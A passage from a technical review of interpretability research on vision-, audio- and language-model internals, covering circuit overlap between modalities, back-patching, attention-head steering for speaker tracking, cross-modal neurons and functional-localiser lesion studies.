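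Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the data parts have completely different functions. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that components selected for reading words cannot do the same job on image patches, and vice versa. Both sets might still carry out the same steps on inputs in different formats.

The image positions matter here, although scoped lesions of experts did little harm at image tokens in two of three models. These results need not conflict, because a circuit also includes attention heads, and counterfactual activations supply information about the wrong picture, while lesions only remove information.

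The division between data and question may also depend on their order. In these prompts the data came first, so the model processed a list of words before it had any information about the question. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) put the question before the image in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. A simple classifier could then predict from an object's image tokens whether the question concerned that object. With control prompts that contained no question, the classifier did no better than chance.

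Song and colleagues also extracted the direction in the vectors that marks an object as relevant. When they added it to the vectors for a blue cross while asking how many green shapes the picture contained, the model could count one shape too many. This kind of intervention changed the answer as intended about 60% of the time in counting, and nearly always in the easiest of their other tasks. When the question comes before the image, some of the processing that Nikankin and colleagues found at the question tokens may therefore happen at the image tokens.

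### What could exaggerate the separation

Components are specific to a position, so a head that contributes at the word "many" in one version and at the next word in the other counts as two different components. This could lower the overlap at the question. It cannot explain the result at the data tokens, where the researchers ignored position because they had no way to match words to image patches.

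Unequal circuit sizes also limit the overlap. If a text circuit with 7% of the components lay entirely inside an image circuit with 15%, the raw overlap would be 7/15, or 0.47. Random circuits of these sizes would overlap by about 0.05, so the corrected score could not exceed 0.44. For the ordering task in Qwen2-VL, the circuits contain 2% and 8% of the components, so the raw overlap could not exceed 0.25. These sizes are for whole circuits, and the ceiling for the question tokens alone may differ, but 12% is probably a larger share of the possible overlap than it appears.

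The 80% faithfulness threshold determines the circuit sizes. Seven of the 15 image circuits contain exactly 20% of the components, and no text or image circuit contains between 10% and 20%, which suggests that the search took coarse steps in this range. Two of the seven, for factual recall in Pixtral and Gemma 3, have a faithfulness of 93% to 95%, so smaller circuits might also have met the threshold. Overlap scores at several thresholds would show how much the separation between text and image circuits depends on the one chosen.

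A random circuit is also a weak baseline. Two searches for the same text circuit, each using half of the prompts, would not select identical components either. If those two circuits overlapped by only 30% in the question part of the prompt, the 12% overlap between modalities would be much less striking.

Finally, the separation between text and image circuits depends on how finely researchers divide the model. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) applied attribution patching to whole attention and feed-forward blocks, using factual questions about things that were either named or pictured. Two sites mattered in text-only models, the early layers at the tokens of the name and the middle-to-late layers at the final token. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL also used both sites when given a picture instead of a name, while three older models from the LLaVA family used only the later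 one.

Both studies include the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Its circuits for names and photographs share very few neurons and heads at the data tokens, but at the level of whole blocks, they occupy similar layers. These results are compatible because each feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, so two circuits can use the same block but different neurons within it.

Some circuits seem to serve two modalities. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) examined how transformers learn to infer a task from examples in the prompt. Training on one modality built the circuit for this, and further training on two modalities refined it. Zeroing the second modality's inputs lowered accuracy from over 96% to 33.6%, while zeroing the first modality's inputs lowered it to 6.3%. The circuit evidently used both modalities but depended more on the first.

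### The semantic hub hypothesis

If the question and answer parts work equally well for pictures and text, the two kinds of data must reach them in a compatible form. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that models convert different kinds of input into a shared space in their middle layers, where inputs with similar meanings have similar vectors. They borrow the idea from a theory of the brain in which a hub in the anterior temporal lobe combines information from regions that each handle one sense. They also propose that the shared space can be partly read through words from the main training language, usually English.

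Their first test compares similarities. For a picture, its caption and an unrelated caption, the hypothesis predicts

sim(picture, its caption) > sim(picture, unrelated caption)

where sim is the cosine similarity between vectors in the same layer. On 1,000 captioned photographs, the prediction held on average in two vision-language models, LLaVA and Chameleon, although neither model's training had explicitly rewarded such similarity.

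Wu and colleagues' second test uses the logit lens, which applies the decoder's final scoring step to a vector from an earlier layer to find the word closest to it. They gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images. In some middle layers, the closest word in the whole vocabulary was the right colour for just over 20% of image patches.

To check whether the shared space affects the answer, they showed Chameleon images with two colours. At the patches of one colour, they replaced the vectors with the output vector for a third colour's name minus that for the original colour's name. Chameleon then tended to report the third colour instead of the original. The second colour served as a control, because an intervention that only made the model more likely to produce the new word could have changed both colours in its answer.

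Nikankin and colleagues also measured how closely image tokens resemble text at each layer. For each image token, they found the most similar token in the matching text at the same layer, then averaged these similarities over the image. The average rose with depth in all three models. They suggest that image tokens come to resemble text too late, after the model has passed information from the data to the question.

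*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) complicates this account. It compares image tokens with the vectors of words in full sentences, taken from several layers. Across 15 vision-language models, 68% of image tokens had a close match that described the picture, according to an automated judge, compared with 24% for the logit lens. Image tokens entering the decoder were already most similar to text vectors from its middle layers and changed little afterwards.

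Similarity measured within the same layer can therefore rise because the text vectors move towards the image vectors. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Krojer and colleagues also found that image tokens typically become more similar to their closest text matches in deeper layers.

Evidence from learned features, rather than neurons, also suggests that visual and verbal processing merge gradually. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) replaced each feed-forward block in a smaller Gemma 3 model with a transcoder, a network that imitates the block using a few active features at a time. Features that combined visual and verbal meaning appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. When the model received a picture of "1+2", its middle layers contained a visual feature for the numeral 3, so the model may do some simple arithmetic before it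 converts the numbers into a form shared with text. However, Yang and colleagues grouped the features by hand, and they acknowledge that features that carry out a calculation are hard to distinguish from those that represent its result.

### Back-patching

If image tokens resemble text too late in the model, making the later vectors available earlier should improve accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They ran the model on a picture and a question, and saved the vectors of all image tokens in one, three or five neighbouring layers. They then ran the model again on the same prompt, inserting the saved vectors into earlier layers without changing any weights. For arithmetic in Gemma 3, for example, copying the image vectors from layer 32 into layer 5 gave the best result.

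Back-patching raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. It also raised the three models' accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard test with photographs. Repeating the procedure usually lowered accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to the vectors becoming less and less like those the model's weights can handle.

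The size of the gain is uncertain because they report the best combination of layers for each model and task. Qwen2-VL has 28 layers, and the ranges they describe allow 195 pairs of layers, each with three window sizes. The best of so many combinations will usually look somewhat better than it would on new questions. The average gain would also fall to about 3.7 points without Pixtral's 17.8-point gain on sentiment.

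Back-patching sends image tokens through some layers twice, so the extra processing might also explain the improvement. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues applied the same procedure to the text prompts and found smaller gains in about 79% of cases. But text accuracy in Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3 was already about 99% for arithmetic and 97% to 99% for sentiment, so it could hardly rise. The control would be more convincing if they had matched the text and image tasks for difficulty.

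Factual recall improved by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. Venhoff and colleagues found a similar result in three LLaVA models, using questions that each model got wrong but its text-only counterpart got right. Back-patching corrected 13% of the answers. Copying early feed-forward outputs from the text-only model into the best-matching positions corrected 35%, and copying them into random positions corrected 16%. These results support the idea that the model recognises what is in an image too late to use its early layers for recall, but they also suggest that later image vectors are a poor substitute for a name.

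Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, tried the reverse of back-patching in PaliGemma, another Google model. They copied image vectors from early layers into the last few, and the output barely changed. They take this as evidence that image vectors stay much the same throughout the decoder, which would leave back-patching little to improve. But the model may have finished using the image tokens before those last layers, in which case replacing them would have no effect however much they had changed. *DecoMoE*'s success at deleting image tokens partway through the decoder makes this plausible.

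*From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing the computations at image tokens with an average value often did little harm in early or late layers but markedly lowered accuracy in the middle ones. Back-patching may therefore help by giving image tokens a second pass through the middle layers, whether or not it makes the tokens more like text.

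Much of the gap between text and images in everyday use may instead come from models writing less reasoning when they are given images. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3-VL wrote an average of 618 characters per answer when problems came as text and 32 when the same problems came as images. Nikankin and colleagues asked for one-word answers, so shorter written reasoning cannot explain the gap they measured. Written reasoning does matter when models are free to work through a problem. When Venhoff and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on factual questions rose from 28% to 43% for pictures in Qwen2.5-VL, compared with a rise from 30% to 35% for text in the language model it was built on.

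## How models that hear divide their processing

A decoder that receives audio tokens could process them with dedicated components or with components that already processed text. If the model also takes in video, sound may share components with vision or compete with it.

### Heads chosen on text

In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) made recordings in which six people read aloud in turn for about five seconds each, and asked three audio-language models to describe what one of the speakers talks about. The models described the right speaker on 6% to 16% of trials. Guessing would give 16.7%, but the models often described no identifiable speaker, which counted as an error.

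Das then looked for attention heads that attend to whichever segment the question is about. Das asked about each of the six segments in turn and measured each head's attention from the last token of the prompt to every segment. A head's tracking score is the share of its attention to the recording that falls on the segment being asked about, averaged over the six questions. Das kept the 100 highest-scoring heads in each model, out of 1,024 in Qwen2-Audio, 1,024 in Ultravox and 1,600 in SALMONN.

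Das tested these heads by steering them. Before the softmax, Das added a constant B to each head's relevance scores for the tokens of one chosen segment and subtracted B from its scores for the tokens of the other five. With B = 5, the weight of the chosen tokens rises by a factor of e⁵ (about 148) relative to the words of the prompt, whose scores do not change. Steering the 100 heads made the models describe the chosen speaker on 90.7% to 99.0% of trials.

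Das repeated the selection on text-only models, using six transcribed passages labelled "Segment 1" to "Segment 6". The text-only models for Ultravox and SALMONN were the language models they were built from. Qwen2-Audio's decoder has no text-only version, so Das used a related model with the same arrangement of heads. Das then took the positions of the 100 best heads in each text model, such as the fifth head of layer 14, and steered the heads at the same positions in the corresponding audio model.

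| | Qwen2-Audio | Ultravox | SALMONN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right speaker, heads chosen on audio (%) | 98.3 | 99.0 | 90.7 |
| Right speaker, heads chosen on text (%) | 95.0 | 85.0 | 80.8 |
| Right speaker, random heads (%) | 12.5 | 45.0 | 15.0 |
| Positions shared by the audio and text sets | 66 | 71 | 74 |
| Shared positions expected by chance | 24.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The first row comes from recordings that Das kept out of the search. The next two rows come from 20 recordings used to choose the audio heads, although the text-based selection used no audio.

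The chance figures account for depth. Two sets of 100 heads scattered randomly over 1,024 positions would share about 10, but both sets cluster in the middle layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance. If a layer has 32 heads and the two sets contain 8 and 12 of them, they would share 8 × 12 / 32 = 3 heads on average by chance. Das therefore drew random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the real sets, and these shared about 20 heads with the real ones.

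Ultravox's developers never changed its decoder, so any head in it that handles sound must have come from the original text model. Qwen2-Audio is more informative because its developers trained the decoder together with the audio encoder, which could have produced new heads for sound. Yet two thirds of its tracking heads are in the same positions as in a related text model.

It is less clear whether the shared heads matter because they are shared. In Qwen2-Audio, the 66 shared heads alone steered the model correctly 97.5% of the time, but random sets of 66 from the same 100 tracking heads averaged 93.6%. In SALMONN, the shared heads did worse than random sets of the same size (77.5% against 86.4%). About two thirds of the tracking heads are enough to steer the models, regardless of which ones are chosen.

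Das offers only narrow evidence for the conclusion that audio models track speakers with mechanisms inherited from text. The task concerns what people say, which a transcript also contains, so the result may not extend to tone of voice or to non-speech sounds such as a dog barking. The speakers also occupied the same stretches of every recording, so the attention heads could be tracking position in the recording rather than voice. The unaltered models fail the task. Steering shows that these heads can determine which speaker a model describes, but not that the model normally relies on them.

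The steering is also less selective than it appears. At B = 5 in Ultravox, only 17% of the attention the chosen segment gained came from the other speakers. About 42% came from the prompt and 41% from the attention sink, an early token where heads place attention they do not otherwise use.

### Heads that attend to sound

A simpler way to find heads for sound is to rank them by the share of their total attention that falls on the relevant segment. Gandikota and Bau had introduced this score for vision-language models, and Das compared the tracking score with it.

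Suppose one head gives 12% of its attention to each of the six segments, whatever the question. Another gives only 3% to the whole recording, but 90% of that goes to the segment the question is about. The first head ranks higher by total attention to that segment, with 12% against 2.7%. But only the second head's attention follows the question, and its tracking score is 0.9, compared with 1/6 for the first.

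In Qwen2-Audio, 69 heads were in the top 100 of both rankings, but SALMONN had only 37 such heads and Ultravox only 4. Steering the heads with the most attention still worked fairly well in Qwen2-Audio (64.7%) and SALMONN (80.7%). In Ultravox, the description matched the right speaker on 1.7% of trials and no speaker on 69.7%. The two sets of heads in Ultravox have average depths of 6.2 and 22.8 layers, and Das did not steer random heads in the early layers. The failure may therefore be due to the depth of the heads rather than how they were ranked.

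Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, also measured attention to sound, but they selected heads by how strongly it correlated with whether the model answered correctly. For each head in Qwen2-Audio, they used the share of attention that went to the whole recording. The 20 heads with the strongest correlations, positive or negative, are their "audio-specialist" heads. A head can therefore qualify even if little of its attention goes to sound on average, as long as that share correlates strongly with accuracy.

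They then ran the model on each recording and on silence of the same length. They took the difference between the two vectors at the last prompt token in each layer that contained specialist heads, and added a weighted sum of these differences to the model's final vector:

h* = h + β Σ w(l) × (h(l, sound) − h(l, silence))

Here w(l) is the fraction of the 20 heads that are in layer l, and β sets the strength. Accuracy on MMAU, a test of speech, music and environmental sounds, rose from 49.2% to 57.3% in Qwen2-Audio and from 64.5% to 69.4% in R1-AQA, a related model. Using 20 random heads to choose the layers raised accuracy by only 2.2 and 2.0 points.

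The formula uses the heads only to choose and weight layers. The same number of random heads from each layer would give exactly the same result, so the largest gains are evidence about layers. A separate experiment gives better evidence about heads. Glazer and colleagues strengthened the output of the specialist heads, which raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy to 54.3%, compared with 49.4% when they strengthened random heads.

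The two studies conflict over what the heads are specialised for. Glazer and colleagues argue that audio-relevant computation is concentrated in a small group of specialist heads. Das finds that heads chosen on audio are largely the same as those chosen on text. The name "audio-specialist" goes beyond the evidence, because Glazer and colleagues never measured how the heads behave on text. But Das does not refute their selection method, because he tested a different attention score on a different task. Applying the correlation method to transcripts in a text-only model would show whether it too selects inherited heads.

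### Neurons shared by sound and text

*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines properties of sound that a transcript usually omits. It tests whether three models recognise emotions, speakers' gender, spoken languages and animal sounds with neurons that also respond to written descriptions, such as "The speaker feels angry."

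For each label, the researchers ranked neurons by how much more active they were on recordings with that label than on recordings with the others. They did the same for the written descriptions, and called the neurons near the top of both rankings "cross-modal concept neurons". The two rankings shared more top neurons when their labels matched, such as an angry voice and the description of one, than when they didn't. The difference was significant in all nine combinations of model and task that had enough labels to test.

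Comparing whole vectors would have missed most of this. In every case, less than 10% of the variation in cosine similarity between the audio and text vectors was explained by whether their labels matched, because neurons unrelated to the label dominate that measure. Low similarity between whole vectors is therefore weak evidence against a shared representation of a particular concept. Wu and colleagues relied partly on such similarities to support the semantic hub hypothesis.

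Lin and colleagues then ran two causal tests. In the first, they steered the shared neurons using activations from text alone. To make a model hear a sad voice as happy, they took the neurons' average activations on descriptions of happy speakers, subtracted those on descriptions of sad speakers, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed the recording. In the second, they zeroed the shared neurons for all of a task's labels, increasing the number of neurons until accuracy fell by more than 10% of its original value and stayed down. They counted the lesion as selective if the task showed this drop with fewer neurons zeroed than the other three tasks did.

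| Model | Labels where steering beat random neurons | Tasks with a selective lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 18 of 24 | 4 of 4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 17 of 24 | 4 of 4 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 7 of 24 | 2 of 4 |

Steering could make Qwen2.5-Omni report "happy" for every silent recording, compared with 20% without steering and 45% with the best random set. In the lesion test, zeroing 1,618 neurons impaired its recognition of emotions, while the other tasks were not impaired until about 72,000 were zeroed. Some other lesions required far more neurons than the emotion lesion did. For example, Audio Flamingo 3 lost accuracy on gender only after about 74,000 were zeroed, and that result was selective in just 39% of resamples of the test questions.

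DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a written transcript whenever it detects speech. The transcript may explain why the model can still identify a language after the lesion, but not why the lesion for animal sounds was unselective, because those clips almost never come with a transcript. The model's decoder is also frozen and comes from a different family of models.

The models therefore rely on the shared neurons in most of these tasks. But zeroing the neurons that responded most specifically to audio was about as damaging, so the lesions do not show that a neuron is important because it is shared.

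The lesions may also have affected how the models read the answer options, because the questions were multiple-choice and Lin and colleagues zeroed the neurons at every token. A model without its neurons for "happy" might recognise a happy voice but misread the option. They checked this for emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni by zeroing neurons only at audio tokens, and the lesion remained selective. That result is the best evidence that the shared neurons help to process the sound itself.

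Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, ran a similar test between sound and vision. In three models, they found the 0.5% of neurons most specific to each of five emotions, once using speech recordings and once using photographs of faces. They then zeroed each set during both tasks. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the emotion each set was chosen for.

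| Task | Neurons chosen on | Gemma 4 (12B) | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Faces | −25.8 | −10.3 | −10.4 |
| Faces | Speech | −18.1 | −5.3 | −7.2 |
| Speech | Speech | −14.9 | −5.3 | −11.7 |
| Speech | Faces | −8.5 | −4.1 | −7.3 |

Disabling neurons chosen on one modality also impaired recognition of the same emotion in the other, though less than disabling that modality's own neurons did. Disabling random sets changed accuracy by about 1 point at most, and average accuracy on the other emotions never fell by as much as 1 point. This suggests that the models use some of the same neurons to recognise emotion in voices and faces. However, accuracy on speech had little room to fall, because the intact models scored only 27% to 37% with five options to choose from.

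The neurons shared by both tasks may also be processing text. Each question listed the emotions as words, and Zhao and colleagues did not restrict the lesions to audio or image tokens. If a neuron represents the written concept of anger, removing it could harm both tasks even if the neuron does not directly link voices and faces. They randomised the order of the options and had the models answer with a letter, so the neurons probably don't just produce the word "anger", but the models still had to read it.

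Causal evidence is much thinner for sound than for images. In vision-language models, researchers have silenced every expert at image tokens alone and swapped parts between the circuits for images and text. The studies by Das and by Glazer and colleagues strengthened or redirected heads but removed none, so neither shows that a model needs them. Lin and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues did test need, but they lesioned only neurons and tested only the model's ability to choose among a few labels. None of the four studies compares a lesion at audio tokens with the same lesion at text tokens across a range of tasks. A comparison of this kind changed the interpretation of Qwen3-VL's dual-use experts.

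### When sound and vision conflict

Videos make it hard to tell whether a model uses the sound, because a picture of a barking dog already suggests the bark. For *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the soundtracks of half of their 500 videos with unrelated ones. They asked the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni to describe what it saw and heard, and another language model scored the descriptions against human-written captions. The score for sound was 60% on the original videos and 23% on the altered ones. The model often left out the real sounds and described ones that visible objects might have made.

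The model still represented the missing sounds internally. Selvakumar and colleagues applied the logit lens to the audio tokens and found words such as "engine", "horse" and "keyboard", sometimes in Chinese. Judged in the same way, these words captured 61.4% of the audio content. The abstract places this information in intermediate layers, but in the detailed results the meaningful words appear mainly in the last five layers.

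The gap between 61.4% and 23% probably overstates how much information the model fails to use. A list of words read from many audio tokens is more likely to include the right sound than a description that names only a few sounds. Being able to read a word from a token also does not show that later computation could use it.

Blocking attention gives more direct evidence. When the researchers stopped the words of the answer from attending to audio tokens, scores for descriptions of the altered soundtracks fell by up to half, with the largest drop in the final layers. Blocking attention to the video tokens in those layers instead improved the descriptions of sound by about 50% in relative terms. Vision therefore interferes with the use of sound, at least when the two disagree. Blocking audio did not affect descriptions of the picture, so sound showed no such interference with vision.

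Selvakumar and colleagues trace the bias to training. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-VL, which takes no audio input and which they treat as Qwen2.5-Omni's vision-language base model. Of the tokens Qwen2.5-Omni generated to describe sounds, 66% were also Qwen2.5-VL's top prediction and 85% were among its top three.

These figures overstate the resemblance. At each step, Qwen2.5-VL received the answer Qwen2.5-Omni had written so far, and after "the sound of a heli" the next token is easy to predict without the audio. The comparison also included the unaltered videos, where even a model that used the sound perfectly would often give the answer the picture suggests. The resemblance is consistent with a bias inherited from visual training, but training the same model on more varied combinations of sound and video would test this more strongly.

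### From sound and image to the answer

In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) traced how information from sound and video reaches the answer to a multiple-choice question in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. They blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens in seven neighbouring layers at a time. A large drop in the probability of the model's answer meant that the blocked connection mattered.

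For videos with sound, information passed from the audio and video tokens to the question tokens in the middle layers, and from the question tokens to the last token in the late layers. Blocking the direct route from the audio or video tokens to the last token had little effect. Identifying what someone said drew on both sound and video, while identifying what someone did drew mostly on video.

Information took a different route when a prompt contained separate images and recordings. In one task, the model received four images and a question, followed by a sound, and had to choose the image that matched the sound. Information from the images and the question collected at the sound's tokens before reaching the last token. A parallel route ran from the images to the letters of the answer options. In both set-ups, information gathered at tokens late in the sequence, probably because only those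 tokens can attend to all the earlier inputs.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues dispute that sound and vision combine in the deepest layers. Attention to video rises sharply at layer 31, but it goes mainly to a few image tokens that act as attention sinks. When they stopped all text tokens from attending to sound and video from that layer onwards, accuracy was 42.5%, compared with 42.2% before. Deleting the audio and video tokens after layer 26 and most of the question after layer 29 changed accuracy on four tasks from the same benchmark by at most 1 point.

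They suggest that the deep integration in the captioning study may also reflect sinks. Sinks could explain the attention patterns, but not the effects of blocking. A sink carries no information about the input, so blocking it would be unlikely to make descriptions of sound better in one case and worse in the other. The difference between the tasks is a more likely explanation, which Suharitdamrong and colleagues also allow for. The model can choose a letter by forming a single decision at the question tokens, but it may have to return to the sound and the video for each new detail in a caption.

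### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

*Partial information decomposition* is a way to measure how much two inputs contribute to an answer separately and together. Suppose a clip shows either a violin or a flute, and the answer to a question about it is equally likely to be one of two options. The clip can then supply one bit of information about the answer:

- If the question is which instrument is visible, and the soundtrack is unrelated to the picture, the bit is unique to the video.
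- If the picture and the sound always match, and the question is which instrument is playing, the bit is redundant, because either input is enough.
- If the picture and the sound vary independently, and the question is whether they match, the bit is synergistic. Neither input alone says anything about the answer, but the two together settle it.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, applied this to the answers that models give, whether right or wrong. Once the question is fixed,

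information from video and sound = unique to video + unique to sound + redundant + synergistic

They estimated the parts by comparing a model's answers when it received both inputs with its answers when they replaced the sound or the video with random vectors that had the same average and spread as the real ones. The table shows the results for questions about music videos that were meant to require both sound and video. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent.

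| Model | Unique to video | Unique to sound | Redundant | Synergistic | With sound | Without sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 (7B) | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 57.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (3B) | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.003 | 0.21 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.004 | 0.32 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

Video contributed more than twice as much unique information as sound, and synergy made up only 10% to 13% of the total. Giving the models the wrong video also lowered accuracy more than giving them the wrong soundtrack. Information unique to video appeared first across the layers, while synergy and information unique to sound rose later. Fang and colleagues conclude that models that accept both inputs still combine them poorly.

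The questions may partly explain this. Removing the sound lowered accuracy by only 2 to 4 points, so many of the questions the models answered correctly may not have required it. On questions about sound alone, removing it lowered accuracy by 13 to 26 points, so the models do use sound when the picture is not enough. The near absence of redundancy is also surprising for music videos, in which viewers can often both see and hear an instrument. It may result from the estimation method, which averages each input into a single vector and relies on random vectors that the model was not trained on.

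The decomposition describes how the inputs influence the answer, not which parts of the model carry that influence. The same neurons could carry the unique information from video and from sound, while redundant information could pass through different neurons.

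## Functional localisers applied to language and vision-language models

Neuroscientists find brain regions such as the face area with a short test called a functional localiser. Some researchers use this method to look for specialised parts of a model. They compare how strongly each unit responds to two sets of stimuli, then delete the units whose responses differ most between the sets.

### The localiser as an algorithm

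AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted the localiser for the brain's language network to text-only models. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose two sets of stimuli that differ in the function of interest but are otherwise similar. For language, the sets were 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, both from brain-imaging experiments.
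2. Run the model on every stimulus and record every unit. Here a unit is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units.
3. Reduce each unit's activity to one number per stimulus, either its activation at the last token or its average over all tokens.
4. Calculate a contrast statistic for each unit, which measures how reliably it responds more to the first set than to the second.
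5. Rank the units by this statistic and keep a fixed fraction from the top, usually 1%.
6. Set the selected units to zero, test the model, and compare the loss with the loss from zeroing the same number of random units.

The contrast statistic is Welch's t:

t = (mean A − mean B) / √(s²A/nA + s²B/nB)

The means are the unit's average responses to sets A and B, s² is the variance of its responses within a set, and n is the number of stimuli in the set. A unit scores high if the difference between its average responses is large compared with how much its responses vary within each set.

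The t-value depends strongly on the number of stimuli. Suppose a unit averages 1.0 on sentences and 0.6 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 in both sets. With 240 stimuli in each set, t is 4.4, which is very unlikely to arise by chance. With 10 in each set, t is 0.9, and a unit with no preference would exceed that about one time in five.

Removing such a unit is also more drastic than removing a neuron or an attention head, because it erases everything earlier layers have added to that coordinate of the residual stream.

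### Language units in text-only models

AlKhamissi and colleagues located language units in 18 models and removed them in ten, none larger than 13 billion parameters. They then tested these ten on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which measure knowledge of grammar, and GLUE, which measures broader language understanding. The table shows the average score (%) on the three tests for four of the models and for all ten.

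| Model | Intact | Without 0.125% (language) | Without 1% (language) | Without 1% (random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Mean of all ten | 73.3 | 61.0 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

Removing 1% of units lowered the models' scores by 28.5 points on average when the units were language-selective and by 2.4 points when they were random. In BLiMP, the model chooses between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, so guessing gives 50%. Six of the ten models scored between 49% and 56% on it without their language-selective units. Smaller lesions had less consistent effects. Removing 0.125% of units lowered Gemma-2B's average by 24 points and LLaMA-3.1-8B's by less than 2.

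On new stimuli, the selected units still responded more to sentences than to scrambled sentences, nonsense sentences with intact grammar, or scrambled nonsense. The brain's language network shows a similar pattern. Like that network, the units also responded more to sentences than to arithmetic or computer code.

To compare models with the brain more directly, AlKhamissi and colleagues used two fMRI datasets from people reading sentences. They trained a linear regression to predict activity in the language network from a model's units, then tested it on held-out sentences. Small sets of language-selective units predicted this activity significantly better than small sets of random units.

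The lesions do not reproduce the pattern in global aphasia, where other kinds of thinking survive the loss of language. A text-only model receives every problem in words, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot understand any of them without its language units. The lesions therefore show that these units matter for processing text, but not that other abilities can survive without them. The comparison with random units also does not establish whether zeroing these particular units damages the model in general. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest extending the method to multimodal models, which can receive problems as pictures.

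### Mixed results for reasoning and social cognition

Neuroscientists have localisers for other brain networks too. The multiple-demand network responds more strongly to harder tasks, whether they involve numbers, words or space. The theory-of-mind network responds when people think about what someone believes or wants.

AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for counterparts of the multiple-demand network by contrasting 100 hard sums (numbers from 100 to 200) with 100 easy ones (numbers up to 20). For theory of mind, they contrasted 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 about outdated photographs, maps or signs. They then removed the top 1% of units in ten models.

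They report specialised reasoning units in three of the ten models, based on scores on MATH, a four-option mathematics test. The effect was clearest in Phi-3.5-Mini, whose score fell from 40.3% to 32.1% when these units were removed, compared with 41.6% when random units were removed. Reasoning units should matter most for hard problems, but Phi lost 14 points on the easiest level and fewer than 5 on the hardest. Its score on the hardest level had little room to fall, because it was only 31.9% before the lesion and guessing would give 25%. LLaMA-2-13B, another of the three, averaged 29.4% when intact, which is also barely above guessing.

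They tested social reasoning with ToMi, a set of stories in which someone moves an object. The model has to work out where another character thinks the object is. The table shows percentage accuracy on questions about characters who did not see the move and so have a false belief.

| Model | Intact | Without social units | Without random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 |
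| Mistral-7B | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.8 | 93.5 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues report specialised social units in four models, including the first two in the table. In Phi, removing random units did exactly as much damage as removing the social units, and in Qwen2.5-3B it did far more.

Phi's scores also show why a drop in accuracy on false-belief questions is hard to interpret. After either lesion, Phi's accuracy on questions about characters who saw the object being moved rose from 86.4% to at least 96.9%. The lesioned model seems to have answered almost every question with the object's true location, which is right for a character who saw the move and wrong for one who missed it. The lesions may therefore have changed Phi's default answer without affecting any process specific to beliefs.

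*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a larger scale, with 11 language models and 5 vision-language models of 3 to 90 billion parameters. It used the same two localisers, but three social tests instead of one. It compared removing the top 1% of units with removing the bottom 1%, which had the lowest t values, and with removing 15 random sets.

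Removing the top units was not significantly worse than removing the controls on any test. On MATH, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than removing the top ones. Jamaa and colleagues also removed the arithmetic units and gave the language models the social tests. On all three, accuracy fell more than it did when they removed the social units. These results led them to question whether contrast localisers find units that cause performance.

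The comparison with the bottom units is weaker evidence against the method than it looks, because some of those units may be important for mathematics. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least active during the task, but the lowest t values belong to units that respond more to the control stimuli, in this case easy sums. Units with no preference have a t near zero and rank in the middle. Jamaa and colleagues also use signed activations, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues compared only magnitudes. With signed activations, a unit that goes from −1 on easy sums to −5 on hard ones ranks near the bottom, even though it responds strongly to difficulty.

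The result for the arithmetic units is harder to explain away, but the social localiser was less reliable than the arithmetic one. It had 10 stimuli in each set rather than 100, so chance probably played a larger part in choosing its units. If the social units are little better than a random set, ablating almost any set of units that matter to the model could do more harm than ablating them.

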